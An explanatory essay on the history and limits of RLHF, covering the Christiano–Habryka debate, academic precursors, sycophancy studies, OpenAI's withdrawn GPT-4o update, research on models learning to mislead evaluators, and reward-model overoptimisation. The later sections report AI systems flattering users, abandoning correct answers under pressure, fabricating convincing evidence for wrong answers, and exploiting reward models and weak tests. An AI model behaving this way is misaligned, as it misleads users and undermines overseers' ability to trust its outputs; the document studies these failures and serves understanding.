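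Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, keeps the human comparisons and removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues had worked out that a perfectly trained policy multiplies the original model's probability for each text by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Turned round, the same relation gives the reward that a policy implies:

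r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant

As before, π and ρ are the probabilities under the policy and the original model, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The constant is the same for every answer to one request, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write answer A but equally likely to write answer B. The implied rewards differ by 0.69, and the formula gives a 67% chance that a person prefers A. If the person prefers A, training makes A more probable and B less so. This method is much simpler to run than RLHF, and Meta reported in 2024 that it had used it for Llama 3, partly because it needed less computing. Its drawback is that the policy learns only from answers someone has already compared, whereas a reward model can score new ones.

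Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in December 2022, kept the reward model but replaced human judges with a language model for part of the work. The language model compared two answers against a list of written principles, and its choices trained the reward model on harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. OpenAI's critique-writing model had instead helped human judges to see more.

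Rewards that a program can check need no judge at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passed its tests. It avoided a learned reward model because the policy might find ways to exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning. For these tasks, developers have returned to the written reward functions that Christiano and colleagues wanted to replace. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, however, and for general requests DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, with reward models that had learned from preferences.

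Other developers described mixtures of training methods in 2025. In February, OpenAI listed supervised fine-tuning and RLHF among the methods used to train GPT-4.5, and in May, Anthropic listed human feedback alongside its written principles for Claude 4. Neither company published how much each method contributed.

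## Would others have built it without safety researchers?

ChatGPT's success brought a dispute among safety researchers into the open. In late January 2023, about eight weeks after the launch, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to answer people who thought his work had done more harm than good. His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Both men worry about advanced AI, but they disagreed about what would have happened if Christiano had worked on something else.

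### Christiano's case and Habryka's reply

Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". It becomes more valuable as models improve, so companies would have turned to it once it became profitable. His team did the work before it was commercially important. He expected safety research in general to account for little of the progress in AI capabilities, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed up that progress.

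He also thought that RLHF explained little of ChatGPT's success. It mattered more, he thought, that ordinary users could talk to ChatGPT directly, that anyone could easily try it, and that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

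Habryka replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to making money from language models. He said GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half without producing anything like ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument. He added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow, which he didn't mention, is also a poor counterexample because DeepMind employed co-authors of the 2017 paper.

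Habryka was wrong that there was only one difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. As Christiano pointed out, ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT-3.5, was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Habryka's observation about the other laboratories is harder to dismiss.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, if others would have built RLHF anyway, or made him responsible for speeding up AI, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has effects even if someone else would have done it eventually. By the commenter's reasoning, nobody who builds larger language models has any effect either, because others would build them later.

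This answer is right, but it applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If RLHF was bound to arrive a year or two later, its inventors deserve credit for only a year or two of whatever good it did. Habryka complained that people had been inconsistent about this. He recalled safety researchers arguing before ChatGPT that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, though he said he might be misremembering some of his conversations with Christiano.

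### The estimates

The two men put numbers on their disagreement. The numbers measure different things, so the table lists what each one covers.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI arrives a few days sooner |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI arrives 1 to 4 weeks sooner |
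| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on spending | About $10 billion more investment in AI |
| Habryka | The same effect, converted into time | Powerful AI arrives 8 to 16 weeks sooner |

Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during his years at OpenAI. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which is consistent with his other estimate.

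Habryka based his $10 billion figure on total investment in AI in 2023, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to how well AI products were doing, which left $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which Habryka thought was reasonable for what he considered the biggest AI product in years.

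Christiano had first objected that reasoning like this would add up to far more than the total, because someone could make a similar case for the invention of the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI and many other causes. He later conceded part of the point, because the effects of independent causes combine by their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² equals 100². Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion, which was 2% to 5% of the total.

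A third commenter thought the total was inflated. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together spent $50 billion. Applying Habryka's percentages to that total would give between $1 billion and $2.5 billion for ChatGPT, although this leaves out start-ups.

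Christiano and Habryka differed more over how much extra investment would speed up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, and a rise lasting a single year by less than a week. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go to companies trying to build powerful AI directly, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

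None of these estimates rests on a model that anyone could check. Christiano called one of his a wild guess and said he hadn't thought much about another. He estimated that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks, and Habryka estimated a few months, which Habryka himself said were not enormously far apart. They disagreed much more about RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, so by his figures RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained without RLHF would have done almost as well, so his estimate of its contribution to ChatGPT's impact is close to zero.

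### The two text-davinci models

The best available test of RLHF's contribution was a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons on similar tasks that suggested "real but modest effects". If RLHF improved the answers only modestly, it probably didn't cause the public's excitement.

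This comparison has three weaknesses. OpenAI stated that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so the two models may differ in other ways. The comparisons also measured average quality, but one commenter guessed that RLHF improved good answers only a little and did more to prevent bad ones, which a company worries about before releasing a chatbot to the public. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, similarly argued that tests on fixed sets of questions show little about how a model will behave when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave.

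The other weakness is that text-davinci-002 was also trained on human feedback. OpenAI trained it partly on answers that models had written and reviewers had rated highly, but didn't use those ratings to fit a reward model. So comparing the two models shows roughly what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, but not how well a chatbot would have done if trained only on examples written by people.

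### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as evidence for his side. Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF was the difference between "an economically viable and unviable product".

The conclusion depends on Branwen's guess, which Microsoft had not confirmed. Christiano accepted the guess but blamed poor training. Sydney often repeated itself, but he noted that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka replied that bad data was a plausible explanation but he doubted it. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

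Other differences between the two chatbots make the case hard to interpret. Sydney could search the web, and some users deliberately published pages for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. "Unviable" was too strong, since Microsoft kept the product and later renamed it Copilot. Sydney does show that a company could release a chatbot built on a powerful model and fail to control its behaviour, but whether RLHF would have prevented that is conjecture.

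### What Schulman would have done

Christiano's main example of someone who would have built RLHF anyway was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. He argued that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success, not because of RLHF. He thought Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

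Schulman's career supports Christiano on this point. As a co-inventor of PPO, he already had half of the method. He got the other half, the reward model trained on comparisons, from OpenAI's safety team. Schulman's team could probably have developed it too, but would have started around 2020, three years after the safety team.

### Researchers without a safety agenda

Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that had no connection to Christiano. No large company had such a team, but several university groups were training language systems on human judgements at about the same time. Their papers don't mention harm from advanced AI as a reason for the work.

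Translation researchers were the earliest. They called their approach bandit learning, after the gambling machine, because the system learns how good its output was but never sees the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* appeared in July 2017, a month after Christiano's paper on games and robots, and cited related work from 2016. It described reinforcement learning as the "de facto standard" for using human ratings as a training signal. But its ratings came from a program that imitated the errors people make.

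At Heidelberg, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used feedback from real people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Thirty university students judged 800 German-to-English translations, sixteen by rating them out of five and fourteen by choosing between pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of judgement, then used reinforcement learning to adapt a translation system trained on general text to TED talks.

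They measured the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person. The system started at 27.0. Training directly on the 800 marks raised it to 27.5, and training on a reward model fitted to the same marks raised it to 28.1. The reward model helped because it could score new translations that nobody had marked. The gain was small compared with supervised training on human translations of the talks, which would have added up to 7 points.

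Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from marks than from comparisons, which reached a score of 27.8. Raters agreed with one another about equally often in both tasks, but agreed more on the marks once the researchers had adjusted for how harsh or generous each person was. The researchers also limited the system's exploration so that it wouldn't produce translations unlike those the reward model had learned from.

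Earlier in 2018, Kreutzer and other colleagues had tried to use 148,000 star ratings from customers to improve the translation of product titles on a shopping site. The attempt failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable. This was a commercial use of human feedback on language four years before ChatGPT, and it had the same problem with careless raters that OpenAI had in 2019 and then paid to solve.

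Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, came closest to the full method. They worked in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and published in the same month as OpenAI's paper on fine-tuning GPT-2. They first showed that human raters judged fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on the ROUGE formula to be good.

Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 news summaries, which they turned into comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. They used the model to train two summarisation systems by reinforcement learning. On a scale of 1 to 3, five people gave the first system's summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52, against 2.27 for a strong rival. Three people rated two versions of the second system on 20 articles. They preferred the version trained on the learned reward for 75% of the articles,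 and the version trained on ROUGE for 15%.

These tests were small, and the systems were much more limited than GPT-2. Reinforcement learning taught them only which sentences to pick from an article. One system used the sentences unchanged, and the other passed them to a separate program for rewording. The researchers also had to add a hand-written bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences. Still, Böhm and colleagues suggested that the same idea could improve translation and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues described the two papers as concurrent work, and said they aimed to study human feedback more generally and "at larger computational scale".

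Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT knew Christiano's 2017 paper when they wrote *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), but they rejected its approach, writing that having people press a button to show their preferences "does not scale". Instead, they collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots and looked for signs of enjoyment in what users typed, such as cheerful words, long replies and the number of times someone wrote "ha". They then trained new chatbots to elicit more of these signs.

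Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the chatbots learned to ask a question in every message and to use as many words as possible, which produced lines such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, they stayed fluent and became more polite and cheerful. The 90 paid testers rated them clearly higher than the chatbots trained without it, but not higher than the original model. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the signs of enjoyment they used didn't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

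Jaques and colleagues also trained a chatbot on users' explicit votes, but it did worse than one trained on cheerful replies. Users seldom voted, even when instructed to, and the researchers took this as evidence that explicit feedback was impractical. OpenAI dealt with this by hiring people to give explicit feedback.

The table compares these projects with OpenAI's 2019 work.

| Work | Human judgements | Learned reward model | System trained | Cites the 2017 paper |
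| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | 800 translations rated | Yes | Translation network | Yes, for its comparison formula |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Signs in 14,232 exchanges | No, hand-written measures | Small chatbots | Yes, as an approach to avoid |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | 2,500 summaries rated | Yes | Sentence selectors | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons per task | Yes | GPT-2 | Yes |

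Influence ran both ways between these groups and OpenAI, which took its drift penalty from Jaques. Without the safety researchers, most of the components would still have existed, but the work would have been on a much smaller scale. Böhm and colleagues had a twenty-fourth as many judgements as OpenAI used for a single summarisation task, and considered their data too small to adjust the language model inside their reward model.

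### Supervised rivals

Systems trained on examples provide a test of Christiano's claim that good example dialogues would have been enough. Stiennon and colleagues compared two summarization models with 6.7 billion parameters each. Workers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of summaries from the model trained on feedback and 20% of those from its supervised counterpart. The feedback model's longer summaries accounted for about a third of its lead in preference tests. The rest is a substantial benefit, although the supervised model had learned from examples of mixed quality.

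Google's LaMDA is the most important rival, because Google had the money, models and researchers to build RLHF independently. Google announced it in May 2021, and Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described it in *LaMDA* (2022). Paid workers chatted with the model and judged whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Google then trained LaMDA to predict these judgements. In use, the model wrote several candidate replies, discarded any it predicted to be unsafe and sent the one with the highest predicted quality.

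LaMDA had something very like a reward model, but Google used it to filter and rank replies instead of training the chatbot by reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that large companies would have started learning from human judgements on their own. It also supports Habryka, because Google hadn't adopted the full method or opened LaMDA to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. Google may have held LaMDA back because it wasn't reliable enough or because Google had more reputation to lose than OpenAI, and RLHF would have helped only with reliability.

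Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or famous people. The service opened to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT. A commenter on Christiano's post cited it as a popular chatbot that seemed to be trained mostly with supervised learning on role-play, but added that the company might have used RLHF without saying so.

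The strongest result for supervised training came in May 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, with no reward model. People judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 example conversations made it much better at long exchanges, which is close to what Christiano had in mind.

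LIMA doesn't settle the matter, because it started from a different underlying model than its rivals did. By 2023 its developers also knew what a good chatbot answer looked like, partly because RLHF had produced so many of them. Even after seeing how far 1,000 examples could go, Meta still thought comparisons were worth paying for, and it used RLHF for Llama 2, released two months after LIMA.

Schulman's view falls between Christiano's and Habryka's. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. According to a summary by the note-taking app TwinMind, he thought they could have come close if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, but that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match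 such answers perfectly. People would have had to edit the model's own answers, train it on the edited versions and repeat.

On this account, ChatGPT didn't need a reward model or reinforcement learning, but it did need people to keep correcting the system's own output as it changed, which Christiano had proposed in 2015. His claim about "good dialogs" is therefore too strong if he meant a single batch of examples.

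Later evidence has not changed the argument much. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests in 2025, although it had no safety agenda and was keen to cut costs. Ngo's 2026 criticism of OpenAI's language papers implies that someone with purely commercial motives could have done the same work, but it doesn't show that anyone was about to.

### The idea, the working method and the date

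The idea of learning a reward from human judgements and training a system on it did not depend on safety researchers. Academics had it by 2012, and Böhm and colleagues applied it to language without citing Christiano. They were not fully independent of him, because they cited Kreutzer, who had used his work. But the Darmstadt group had already published on learning from preferences in 2018, and the formula they needed dated from 1952.

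Safety researchers have a much stronger claim to making the method work at scale. OpenAI's safety team was the first to apply it to large language models, and spent years solving problems that the academics had met but lacked the resources to solve, such as careless raters and unstable training. Every company known to have built the full method before ChatGPT had ties to the 2017 authors. Among other companies, Google came closest, but in January 2022, sixteen months after OpenAI's summarisation paper, it was still only ranking replies.

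Someone else would very probably have taken the remaining step, because companies wanted usable chatbots and the reinforcement learning algorithms were public. A reasonable guess is that safety researchers brought the method forward by one to three years. The lower figure applies if Schulman's team or Google would have started soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Others might also have used repeated supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers instead of reinforcement learning.

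The chatbot boom probably shifted by less than that. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 and could have released a chatbot trained on edited dialogues around the same time as ChatGPT. Habryka's best counterargument is that OpenAI might have held such a chatbot back, as Google held back LaMDA, because it would have been easier to provoke. OpenAI staff did say that training on human preferences had reassured them about the release. Even so, several companies had capable models and a reason to sell them, so a delay of months is more likely than one of years. The effect on when powerful AI arrives would be smaller still, and neither Christiano's estimate of weeks nor Habryka's estimate of months can be tested against anything that has happened since.

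## What safety researchers predicted about the method, and what happened

We can't know how the 2010s would have gone without safety researchers, but we can check their predictions against what happened. The table lists predictions they wrote down before the outcome. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, warned in a September 2021 blog post that training on people's judgements could produce work that appeals to the judges but is wrong.

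| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Christiano: ratings go out of date as the system changes | Mostly right. Atari agents went wrong when feedback stopped early, but GPT-2 learned a style without fresh feedback |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues: an agent could learn Atari games from few reward signals | Right in 2017, with thousands of comparisons per game |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues: a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward function | Right in 2018 and repeatedly since |
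| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues: a judge may fail to notice plagiarism | Half right. In 2019 raters noticed copying and rewarded it |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues: more capable systems find more loopholes in their training | Not seen in a 2022 test on two sizes of language model |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues: human feedback will suit dialogue | Right in 2022 |
| September 2021 | Cotra: training on judgements can reward appealing errors | Right. Researchers measured flattery in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering model in 2025 |
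| August 2022 | Leike, Schulman and Wu: the method will weaken on work that people can't evaluate | Open. The main experiment is in dispute |

Most of these predictions came true in some form, but they were easy to satisfy because they described a kind of success or failure without saying how common it would be or when it would appear. The general warning was also not new, since Amodei and colleagues took it from economics, where Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

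Amodei and colleagues proposed an Atari agent that could read the score on the screen, and imagined that an agent that couldn't see the score might need only a handful of requests for its reward. Christiano's 2017 team blacked out the score, which made the task harder, and needed 5,500 comparisons. Amodei and colleagues also suggested fixing a reward function before training so that an agent couldn't interfere with it, but they warned that a fixed function couldn't keep learning and might have other weaknesses. In 2018, new agents trained from scratch exploited frozen reward models, which had the weakness Amodei and colleagues had described.

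They were less accurate about the risk to people who give an agent its rewards. They wrote that the agent would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward", but the failures researchers have since measured in chatbots are flattery and persuasion, which are milder.

### Money and timetables

Christiano's posts of 2014 to 2016 and the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 contain no forecast that human feedback would help turn language models into a popular product. The 2019 remark about dialogue comes closest.

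Habryka wrote in 2023 that he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to making money from language models. He recalled that Christiano had thought a large effect quite unlikely, reasoning that if the lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, more people who wanted to make AI powerful would already be working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old online comments.

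Christiano's reply didn't address this recollection directly. If he made the argument Habryka attributes to him, it fits badly with his own account that most researchers had wrongly dismissed training on human evaluations as impractical. Researchers who dismissed the method could also have missed its commercial value. But the forecast was wrong only if RLHF contributed a great deal to ChatGPT's success, which Christiano still denies.

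Habryka had not expected ChatGPT to gain users as quickly as it did. When he read about its growth, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Christiano has admitted two forecasting errors. One was his timetable for applying the method to language, which he later judged too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had planned for the work to take about a year from mid-2017, but it took 27 months, ending with the GPT-2 paper of September 2019.

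His other error was to underestimate, by a factor of about 100, how large a model debate and amplification would need. By his account, most follow-up work didn't go well even on GPT-3 and began to succeed only on later models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF when it became useful and spent the intervening years on approaches that worked on small models.

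These are recollections too, so they don't belong in the table. They are more believable than most because they count against the person who gave them.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

A policy can earn a high score for bad work in two ways. Sometimes people approve of the bad work, as they did in 2017 when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. Even a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would then teach the policy to produce such work. In other cases the reward model predicts approval that people wouldn't give, as happened in 2020 with summaries from the most heavily trained policies. More comparisons can correct this second kind of error.

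Flattery falls mainly under the mistakes people make. Researchers call it sycophancy, or seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all trained on human feedback.

All five assistants tailored what they wrote to the user. They praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it, and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy could fall by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Llama 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least. If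 a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet if asked.

To find out whether people had taught this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the worker had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a worker's choice. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%.

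They also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with the user higher than replies that corrected the user. The agreeable reply scored higher than an unexplained correction 95% of the time. This figure makes the reward model look worse than it was, because the agreeable replies were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

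The effect of training was less clear than the warning suggested. Reinforcement learning on Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds became less common. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed, and the reward model's main fault was failing to remove it.

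In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) investigated where sycophancy comes from. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, from the raw model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. Raw models rarely dropped a stated answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Since the further training includes supervised fine-tuning, RLHF can't be the only cause. The researchers also found another kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

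*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on preferences strengthens sycophancy, and criticises earlier evaluations for showing where it occurs without identifying a cause. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that studies of sycophancy also don't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The same deferential answer may seem servile to one person and polite to another.

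### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, but the company was more worried by other behaviour, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

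OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments it had made together. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a new memory feature made the effect stronger. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests did not detect the problem, and it had no test for excessive agreeableness. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results.

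This is the clearest public case of the failure Cotra described, and it happened in a product rather than an experiment. It also shows that the source of the feedback matters. Sharma's crowd workers judged answers to somebody else's misconception, while ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages and may well be easier to please. If, as OpenAI said, the older reward had restrained the flattery, the withdrawal is stronger evidence against training on users' votes than against RLHF in general. However, OpenAI was the company at fault, and it didn't publish the data behind its account.

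The withdrawal also supports Christiano's 2014 argument that a system trained on careless approval would fail in ways its overseers could notice and correct. OpenAI's internal checks missed the problem, but the company corrected it within days. Amodei and colleagues had expected overseers to be able to notice and correct failures in simple systems, and were more worried about complicated systems that act over long periods.

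### Persuasive wrong answers

Safety researchers worried more about a system that learns to convince people of something false than about one that flatters users by agreeing with what they already believe. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a 2019 essay by Christiano on the danger that a method meant to control AI could deceive people into believing they are in control. They tested whether ordinary RLHF, with nobody trying to produce a deceptive model, makes wrong answers more convincing.

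Wen and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters and compared how people judged their work on two tasks before and after RLHF. In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, which ten students had ten minutes to check. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one fitted to judgements of arguments about such passages and one to general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

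The table shows how much more often people accepted the model's output after RLHF, and what share of its wrong outputs they accepted before and after.

| Task and reward | Rise in acceptance | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
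| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After RLHF they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, but faulty programs often passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

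The programming result mixes the two kinds of failure. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy when its program passed the task's two easiest tests. The policy learned to exploit this automatic scorer, and people then made the same mistake as the scorer because they wrote similar tests. The question task looked like a simpler case of people being misled.

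In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in that task. The software cut each passage so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound right, because it lacks the information it needs and isn't rewarded for accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

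They then fixed the version that used general votes. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced the underlying model with a newer one and asked it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the policy no longer gained reward while getting worse. They suspected that cut-off text had also distorted the programming task, though it affected only about a third of the problems.

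The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the policy still didn't show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. So the faults alone may not explain the first result. The researchers also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment measured how much ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

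The faults accidentally recreated the situation that safety researchers feared most, in which nobody involved in training can check the answer. In that situation, one model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but the newer model didn't. Because the result depends on which model was used, the experiment is weak evidence for a prediction about much more capable systems. The warning that RLHF will fail on work people can't evaluate remains plausible but mostly untested.

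### How far a reward model can be trusted

The evidence on exploited reward models is much firmer. A month before ChatGPT appeared, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring overoptimisation with people would have required an enormous number of comparisons, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons made by the gold model. They then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

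The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the policy's drift from its starting model, measured by the average log ratio that the drift penalty uses. α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is 1 when d is 1. It peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, falls back to 0.98 by the time d is 5, and reaches zero when d is 7.4. Beyond that the trained policy is worse than the one the developers started with. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before the quality fell.

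Random error alone can't produce this fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then typically be only 1 point better than average, because half of the extra score is random error. True quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. Since the gold score fell, the smaller models must also have made systematic errors on the unusual answers that heavy training produces.

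Gao and colleagues made a successful prediction of their own. For the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best, they chose a formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and then tested it on up to 60,000. It still fitted. Other results were more practical:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.
- A stronger drift penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and gave no better answers for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.
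- A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion.

That last result goes against Taylor and colleagues' expectation that smarter systems would be better at finding loopholes. But a fivefold difference in size is too small to support much of a conclusion about systems far more capable than either one.

The experiment tested only failures of the scorer. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so if it gave flattery high scores, the measurements would count flattery as quality. This makes the results clean but leaves out the problem that Sharma and colleagues studied.

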